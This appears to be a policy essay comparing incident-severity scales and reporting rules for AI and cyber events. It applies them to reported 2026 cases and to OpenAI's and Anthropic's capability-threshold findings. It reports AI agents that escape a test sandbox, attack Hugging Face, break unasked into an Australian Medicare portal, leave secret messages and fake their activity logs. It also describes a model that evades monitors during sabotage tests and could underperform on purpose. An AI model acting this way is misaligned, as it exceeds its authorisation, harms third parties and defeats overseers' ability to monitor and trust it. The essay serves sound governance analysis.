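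*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) criticised PPD-41 for providing no standard method of ranking incidents, which would leave staff to improvise during a crisis. CISA's score partly fills this gap. Timothy Edgar of Brown University, quoted by the Risk and Resilience Hub, doubted that severity levels were much use, because every incident is unique and responders shouldn't spend time debating whether one is a three or a five. That is good advice for the people repairing a network, but somebody has to decide which of several victims gets help first, and a shared scale makes that easier.

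Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has sorted cyber incidents into six categories since 2018, with category 1 the most serious. The NCSC says that only it and law enforcement bodies such as the National Crime Agency can categorise an incident. The table condenses the definitions, some of which the technology news site DIGIT reproduced when the scheme began.

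| Category | Criteria | Who usually leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life | Ministers |
| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, much of the population or the economy | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
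| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or local government | NCSC or law enforcement |
| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Law enforcement |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

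Both scales rank incidents by their importance to the country, so an attack that ruins a small company still ranks low. The British criteria also count "considerable risk" in categories 3 to 5, which lets officials give a higher grade to an attack that has done little damage so far.

The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. The NCSC graded 204 of them as nationally significant (the top three categories), up from 89 the year before. Eighteen of the 204 were in category 2.

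### What counts as a reportable AI incident

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
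- serious harm to property or the environment

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for these reports, with a separate one for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights. Such a breach isn't on the list of harms in Article 3(49). A developer could therefore read the separate deadline as applying even when a breach causes none of the listed harms, or only when one of those harms has occurred. The first reading seems better, because the deadline would otherwise add little.

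California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring

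The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the deception must have shown "materially increased catastrophic risk". It must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model.

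New York's RAISE Act covers essentially the same four kinds of incident, as summarised in Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting them. The deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier models.

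| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | After becoming aware of the model's involvement: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
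| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determination | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these reports goes directly to the public.

### Two incidents of 2026

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking systems, and relied on isolating them from the internet. The models got out through a flaw in an internal service and searched for the test's answers, apparently targeting Hugging Face as a likely source. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 AI agents took part.

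Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. The company published the disclosure on 16 July and also informed the police. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

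In the other incident, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent retrieved some non-public data but, according to the government, did not access any personal information. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

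OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public.

The next table applies each scheme's wording to the known facts. For the national scales, it treats the victim as if it were in the country concerned. Only California's decision on the Hugging Face breach is official.

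| Scheme | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| US scale | Level 2, because it may affect public confidence | Level 1 or 2, because the data was not sensitive |
| UK categories | Category 4 or 5, depending on how serious the impact on the company was | Category 5 on its effects, or 3 if it posed a considerable risk to central government |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Probably not a serious incident | Probably not a serious incident |
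| EU code of practice | Probably reportable within 5 days as a cyberattack | Reportable within 5 days if the breach was "serious" |
| SB 53 | Not reportable, according to the state | Probably not reportable |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same answer as SB 53 if New York reads the words the same way | Probably not reportable |

These low grades contrast with the political reaction. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" about the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also quoted his deputy, Richard Marles, who compared the data to something behind a fence. He said the fence was not high and the information was "not particularly sensitive", but nobody had asked the agent to climb over. Marles was concerned about the agent's conduct, which most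 of the schemes barely consider.

OpenAI sent its email at least 29 days after recording the incident internally, almost six times the code's limit for a serious breach. A deadline would have shortened that delay, but not the 54 days between the agent's break-in and the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident, because the deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware.

California's decision on Hugging Face is debatable. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. The statute counts deception only when it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test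 was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique that subverts monitoring. The state could still reasonably conclude that the faked logs didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but that is harder to decide than whether anyone was hurt.

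### Harm done or safeguards failed

A grade based on harm is easier to check because investigators can count deaths, stolen files and hours of lost service, and a developer can't easily dispute the figures. Grading by harm also protects developers from alarm over events that merely sound frightening.

But the harm an accident does depends partly on luck. The models that attacked Hugging Face were looking for test answers. If their task had led them to a hospital's network, the same failures at OpenAI could have done far more damage. If incidents were graded only by harm, the two cases would get very different grades, even though OpenAI would have to fix the same problems after either.

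SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took a different approach. It would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including when a model acted without a user's request or important controls failed. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar definition, until the state aligned it with California's SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is probably right, judging by the bill's wording, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

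Reporting failed safeguards could also have given an earlier warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face. Under a rule based on harm, an escape that hurts nobody isn't reportable. A rule that covered failed containment would have required OpenAI to investigate and describe the earlier escapes, although a regulator might not have acted in time.

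The hard part of grading an incident is deciding which safeguards failed and how much that matters. Developers deliberately weaken some safeguards to test a model, and a rule that treated every successful attack in a test as an incident would discourage testing. A workable rule would count the safeguards a developer was relying on and ignore those it had chosen to switch off. At OpenAI, it would therefore count the isolation from the internet but not the disabled filters.

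Assessors also have to judge what might have happened, and they can disagree even about what did happen. The explanation accompanying OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a machine-generated entry in an incident database, states that no direct harm had occurred and therefore describes the breaches as events that could plausibly lead to harm. But Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, which could fairly be counted as direct harm.

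### The nuclear event scale

The nuclear industry has combined both approaches since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale. It runs from level 0, for events with no safety significance, to level 7, for major accidents such as Chernobyl. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

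Assessors grade an event separately on harm to people and the environment, on radiation and damaged barriers inside the facility, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should prevent an accident even if one of them fails. The final grade is the highest of the three, so good results in two areas don't lower the grade for a serious failure in the third, as they would with an average.

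In 1989 a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear power station in Spain disabled several safety systems. No radiation escaped, but the event is graded at level 3 because so little protection remained. Level 3 is the highest grade an event can receive for weakened defences alone, so a near miss never ranks as high as an accident that released a lot of radiation.

For most facilities other than operating power reactors, assessors ask how bad the worst outcome could have been and how many independent safety layers still stood in its way. The agency's manual combines the answers like this:

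| Safety layers remaining | Worst outcome at levels 5–7 | Worst outcome at levels 3–4 | Worst outcome at levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Assessors can adjust the result for other factors, such as a poor safety culture.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off the filters, the isolation had failed, and OpenAI's monitoring hadn't stopped the attack. Only the victim's own defences stopped it. The incident therefore belongs in the bottom row. Its grade is 3 if a model of that ability could have caused a disaster, or 2 if the worst possible outcome was more limited. In the Medicare case, no safeguard stopped the agent and neither side noticed at the time. The portal held little of value, so an assessor who considered only it would give a 1, but one who considered what the same agent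 might have done elsewhere could give a 2 or 3.

This gap is the main obstacle to copying the scale. A nuclear facility contains a known amount of radioactive material, which limits the worst outcome. An agent with internet access isn't confined to one site, and nobody knows how much damage it could do. Regulators could use capability thresholds as a rough substitute, automatically placing any incident that involves a model above a developer's cyber threshold in a more serious column. That would at least stop assessors from choosing the worst case after seeing how the incident turned out.

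Layers of protection are also harder to count, because they must be independent. Logging and isolation count as only one layer if someone checks the isolation using logs that the model can fake.

The nuclear scale was also designed to inform the public rather than to guide the emergency response. Japanese regulators graded the Fukushima accident at level 4 the day after the 2011 earthquake, then raised it to level 5 six days later and to level 7 about a month after the earthquake. Grades on an AI scale would need similar revisions. The Hugging Face incident would have received a low grade at first, because nobody yet knew that another company's containment had failed.

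### How low to set the reporting threshold

Minor incidents are much more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn from them sooner. Suppose one containment failure in a hundred causes serious harm, and better safeguards cut failures from 200 a year to 100. A regulator that received reports of all failures would see the improvement at once. If it received reports only of serious harm, it would expect its count to fall from two to one. That drop would be almost no evidence of improvement, because even without better safeguards the regulator would see one case or none in about 41% of years.

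Aviation relies on this reasoning. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, controllers and others, with limited protection from penalties for those who report. Analysts can use these reports to find a confusing procedure before it causes a crash. The NCSC also separates reporting from response. It gives priority to incidents that matter nationally but welcomes reports "for information" about any incident.

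Even a rule that covered every breach would miss some events that are useful to know about. OpenAI agents filled a dormant wiki with posts, an incident that fits none of the European categories cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so other developers don't have to follow it, and OpenAI can change it.

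The strongest practical argument against low thresholds is that they could overload officials with reports. If a developer ran a billion agent tasks and one in a million involved a minor breach of the rules, it would have a thousand incidents to report, more than twice as many as the NCSC handled in a year. Officials might overlook the important ones. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice a single email from OpenAI about the agency's own portal, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. California's emergency office defends SB 53's narrower rule, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

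Low thresholds can also lead to less candour. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach. The suit may be justified, but other developers will notice that OpenAI's disclosures didn't protect it. A company that expects a lawsuit may interpret an unclear definition narrowly, or avoid the kind of review that uncovered the Medicare breach and so leave incidents undiscovered and unreported.

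Both problems are easier to manage if crossing a low reporting threshold doesn't trigger a heavy response. Developers could send short, confidential summaries of minor failures every few months and report serious ones within days. The law could punish concealing a failure more severely than the failure itself, and require developers to review their agents' activity so that they don't benefit from not knowing about failures. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), so at least one large developer might accept some of these measures.

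Regular reports would also help regulators check compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When the threshold is so high that most companies should never reach it, regulators learn little from the absence of reports. If developers also had to report minor failures, and one ran millions of agents for a year without reporting any, the state would have good reason to inspect its records.

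## Deciding that a threshold has been reached

A threshold takes effect only when someone with authority decides that a case has crossed it. Officials can grade the severity of a cyber incident without knowing who caused it, but a government that wants to invoke the law on the use of force must decide who was responsible (attribution), what the operation amounted to in law, and how to respond. These decisions are separate, and governments often attribute an attack and respond to it without classifying it legally.

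### Attribution without a legal label

The NotPetya malware began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their data back. Within hours it had spread from Ukrainian banks and ministries to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

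Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the NotPetya cyberattack. British intelligence analysts judged that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, which on their scale means a probability of at least 95%. Ministers weighed that assessment alongside the wider context and held the Russian government responsible. The United States imposed sanctions the following month, and the European Union did so in 2020. American prosecutors also charged six Russian military intelligence officers. None of these governments said whether NotPetya was a use of force.

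An American court did have to classify the attack. Merck's insurers refused to pay a claim of about $1.4 billion, citing an exclusion in its policies for losses from "hostile or warlike action". In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion didn't apply. The judges were interpreting an insurance contract, so their ruling has little bearing on the UN Charter. But they had to answer because Merck had brought a claim, whereas a government can leave the question open indefinitely.

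Albania came closer to invoking the law on armed attack. On 15 July 2022 hackers disrupted the government's websites and online services, which Albanians relied on for most of their dealings with the state. On 7 September Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, which denied responsibility, and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. Rama later told Politico that his government had considered invoking Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty but decided against it.

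To invoke Article 5, Albania would have had to claim that it had suffered an armed attack. NATO acts by consensus, so a single doubtful ally could have blocked the request. Refusal was a real possibility because the hackers had killed nobody and done no known physical damage, and it would have shown every adversary that an attack on this scale fell below the alliance's threshold. Albania could break off diplomatic relations, an unfriendly but lawful step, without any finding on whether the attack was a use of force.

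Governments have continued to avoid legal labels since 2025. In April of that year, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released water for about four hours. In August, the head of Norway's Police Security Service blamed pro-Russian hackers. Harold Koh had given opening a dam as an example of a cyber use of force, but he meant one that caused a destructive flood, and this release hurt nobody. In December 2025, Denmark's defence intelligence service blamed Russia for a destructive attack on a Danish waterworks in 2024. Danish ministers spoke of hybrid war and summoned the Russian ambassador. Neither the UN Charter nor the North Atlantic Treaty attaches any consequence to the term "hybrid war", though it may sound graver than "use of force".

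Leaders who do choose a label sometimes choose a mild one. In 2014 President Obama called North Korea's attack on the film company Sony Pictures "cyber vandalism", said it was not an act of war, and imposed sanctions within two weeks.

Governments have good reasons to leave out the legal label. If the United States had called NotPetya a use of force, it would have implied, on its own view of the law, that it had a right to respond militarily, and it would have faced pressure to do so. Governments that run their own cyber operations may not want to set a standard that others can apply to them. Using a legal label also invites demands for proof.

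Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued in 2018 that a state has no legal duty to publish the evidence behind an attribution. That may be right for a public statement, but a state that uses force in self-defence may later have to prove its case. The United States justified one of its attacks on Iranian oil installations by pointing to a mine that had damaged an American warship. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the International Court of Justice found the evidence of Iranian responsibility "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept the argument of self-defence.

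### How OpenAI decided on Astra

An AI developer usually has to decide whether its own model has reached a threshold before the model has done any harm. OpenAI's summer 2026 finding on its Astra model is probably the best documented example.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff compile test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It relies on "holistic judgment" rather than on any single score. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

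Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a few weeks before the first finding on Astra. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity |
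| 18 August | Discloses a two-week training pause and says that its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Announces that Astra has reached Critical |
| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI made its first finding on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay releasing Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

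OpenAI also introduced stricter controls. It isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption and protection of the model's weights. Automated monitors checked the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, but let other work continue.

On 18 August OpenAI said that the two-week pause had applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Smaller training runs continued while the largest were on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the model activity it covered.

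Under the monitoring rules, if the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. OpenAI did not treat uncertainty as enough reason to stop Astra's development as a whole.

### The evidence for the finding

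ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's exposure to past flaws may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory.

OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the test program much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. This result is better evidence than the perfect score because the model could not have memorised the answers.

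The system card also compares the two models on other tests. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two in this table.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
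| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These results show a large improvement, but that doesn't prove that a model has reached a particular capability threshold. The system card gives "indicative thresholds" (scores that OpenAI sets in advance) for the biology tests but not for the cyber tests, so the cyber finding depended heavily on expert judgment.

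OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found a way to take control of a computer through a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the browser build being tested lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. Astra succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

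Irregular's results were less dramatic. In its tests, Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. The testers' results may differ because they allowed different amounts of time and computing power, or because they defined "hardened" differently.

One of the two ways to reach the Critical level is to attack "many" hardened systems without human intervention, but the expert tests directly demonstrated success against only one browser and one operating system. Still, if these are widely used, attacks on them could expose a very large number of computers. A strict reader might also count the request to adapt the browser attack as human intervention. OpenAI could have used these doubts to delay the finding, and it deserves some credit for not doing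 so. The finding had limited consequences for OpenAI, however, because the company released the model two days after announcing it.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

If a model has Critical cyber capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when this requirement began and what was enough to end it.

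On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, the duty to halt began only when the company concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The duty could end as soon as OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, even if the company was still putting them in place. By 1 September OpenAI had introduced stricter requirements and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. On this reading, no further halt was due, and the pauses in August went beyond what the rule required.

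OpenAI gives a similar account in the system card, which says that the framework required safeguards even for internal use of Astra and that work that didn't comply stayed paused until it did. Axios also wrote in its August report that the framework required slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

On the less favourable reading, the duty began on 7 August. A company that can't rule out that its model has crossed the threshold has no basis for treating it as below the threshold. If the duty began only once the company reached a firm conclusion, a developer could postpone it by testing slowly. The framework partly supports this reading, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. But OpenAI did not halt Astra's development after 7 August. It continued some training and evaluation, and restarted the large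 run four days before announcing its final conclusion.

Fortune (2026) said the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold, and reported that the two-week pause was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. But the pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. On 18 August OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for it. On 1 September it said it had paused the training after the breach to strengthen its infrastructure. Neither post gives the dates of the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much of it followed the finding of 7 August.

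Under either reading, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the new safeguards met a Critical standard, because the company never published one. The framework refers to an appendix for its High standard but has no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level but did not do so in time.

OpenAI probably complied with the literal wording, largely because it requires so little. But someone who read the rule in 2025 would have expected something much closer to a full stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already warned that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance.

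The dispute could have legal consequences. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released an earlier model. OpenAI denied the accusation, but a violation could have cost it millions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal compliance, describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach and says it may go beyond what the law requires. A promise to halt that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be hard to enforce.

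OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023. On 28 September OpenAI was still working out how to codify its new practices. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from research to release, but it does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 version by early December.

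### A second finding, that the safeguards were enough

To release Astra, OpenAI also had to conclude that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, so this finding mattered at least as much as the first.

Some of the evidence was encouraging. When tested with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI also relied on automated filters, closer monitoring of high-risk accounts and limited access to the most advanced cyber features. In another test, based on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

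However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade detection, it could sometimes get past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures didn't show that the model was reliable in every setting.

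These weaknesses don't prove that the release was a mistake. OpenAI believed that its ordinary safeguards in July would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and it had strengthened them since. But the framework requires only that the Safety Advisory Group be "confident" in the safeguards, and doesn't specify how confident the group must be or what evidence would justify that confidence.

### Anthropic's forecast

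According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic, by contrast, considered its safeguards that summer good enough to prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had reached its own threshold for AI research. The threshold is a doubling of the 2018–2024 pace of progress, and it is met if the company either observes or expects that acceleration. Anthropic relied on expectation, citing its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than what it had observed from current ones.

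Five days earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

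METR appears to have observed a doubling, but it compared the current pace with a more recent period than Anthropic's 2018–2024 baseline. If progress in that period was already faster than the 2018–2024 average, a doubling since then would put Anthropic further past its threshold. However, METR measured well-specified tasks, and models may be improving more slowly at work with less clearly defined goals.

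The cause of the acceleration could matter too. Suppose the pace of progress rises from 1 to 2 and AI assistance accounts for 70% of the increase. Without that assistance the pace would have been 1.3, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.5. The company has then reached a doubling threshold if all acceleration counts, but not if only the part caused by AI counts. Anthropic could therefore accept METR's estimate and still deny that it had observed the relevant kind of doubling.

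Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge whether the acceleration was merely expected. The company said that publishing the evidence could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern if it reveals how Anthropic does its research. But in a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is a reason not to rely on the company's description alone.

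Governments also withhold evidence when they attribute cyberattacks. Several governments reached the same conclusion about NotPetya, which partly made up for the withheld evidence, although they may have shared intelligence. METR's access at Anthropic served a similar purpose. A second evaluator with the same access would have made the finding more credible without revealing anything to competitors.

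Whether Anthropic had "observed" the doubling or only "expected" it affects how people judge its timing. If it had already observed the doubling, it may have been past the threshold for months before announcing it, whereas if it only expected the doubling, it acted early. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer "expected", but it also had a reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a securities filing.

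### Shown, expected or not ruled out

These findings relied on different standards of proof. The British analysts who blamed Russia for NotPetya considered their conclusion almost certain, so they treated it as proven. Anthropic acted on what it expected, while OpenAI acted on 7 August because it could not rule the capability out.

To see which errors each standard produces, suppose developers assess 30 models. The evidence suggests a 10% chance that the model has reached the threshold for ten of them, a 60% chance for another ten and a 97% chance for the last ten. If these probabilities are accurate, about 17 of the models have reached the threshold. The table treats "shown" as a probability of at least 95%, "expected" as more than 50% and "not ruled out" as at least 5%.

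| Standard | Models treated as over the line | Average false alarms | Average misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 10 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Expected | 20 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Not ruled out | 30 | 13.3 | 0 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the "not ruled out" standard does the least harm, equal to about 13 false alarms in total, compared with about 24 for "expected" and about 140 for "shown". If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, "shown" does by far the least harm. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards is usually closer to the first situation, and a state considering military retaliation is closer to the second.

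The right standard therefore depends on the response as well as the threshold. A developer can lift a training pause within a day, so uncertainty about whether a model has a dangerous capability is enough to justify a pause. Albania needed less proof to expel diplomats than it would have needed to ask its allies to go to war. By this reasoning, OpenAI's rule to halt development should apply as soon as the company can't rule out that a model has reached Critical. OpenAI's new controls in August were a partial version of this approach.

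"Expected" also differs from the other standards because it can refer to a capability that no model has yet. If safeguards take six months to build and the capability is likely to arrive in four, a developer that starts building today will be two months late, and one that waits until it can show the capability will be at least six months late. But nobody can check a forecast when a company makes it, and the company may be wrong in either direction. It may also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress to investors or slow progress to regulators.

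The main weakness of "not ruled out" is that developers may eventually be unable to rule anything out. OpenAI retired its tests for the High cyber level because models scored too well for the results to be informative. Unless better tests replace them, every new model will meet the standard, and it will no longer separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Staff may then start to treat the finding as routine.

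OpenAI used more than one standard to judge Astra's biological capabilities. It treated the model as High as a precaution after Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might later change the conclusion. Astra exceeded one of those three thresholds, set at 80%, only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63% to 90%. OpenAI concluded that Astra didn't reach the Critical level because it passed none of the four relevant tests. Those tests measure capabilities only indirectly related to designing a new pathogen, and OpenAI called most of their thresholds preliminary.

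Astra's scores on most of these tests were well below the thresholds, so the conclusion may be right. But OpenAI seems to have required more evidence for the Critical level than for the lower one. Missing a model that could help an expert design a new pathogen would be far worse than missing one that helps a novice with a known threat, so the standard for Critical should be the more cautious one.

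Negative findings will become harder to trust if models learn to underperform deliberately. A model can't fake a working attack on a browser, but it can fail a test that it could have passed. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could underperform without the monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra underperformed deliberately in its capability tests. Still, OpenAI's finding that Astra is below the High level for AI self-improvement rests partly on a score of 78% in a test of debugging research experiments, and a model could deliberately lower such a score.

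## Unclear and deliberately unstated thresholds

A decision-maker can have strong evidence and a sensible standard of proof and still not know whether a case crosses a threshold, because the threshold is worded unclearly. Sometimes this is due to careless drafting, but governments also keep some military thresholds vague on purpose because they believe an opponent who doesn't know exactly where a threshold is will stay further away from it. AI developers' thresholds are often just as vague, which raises the question of whether the same reasoning can justify them.

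### Four kinds of unclarity

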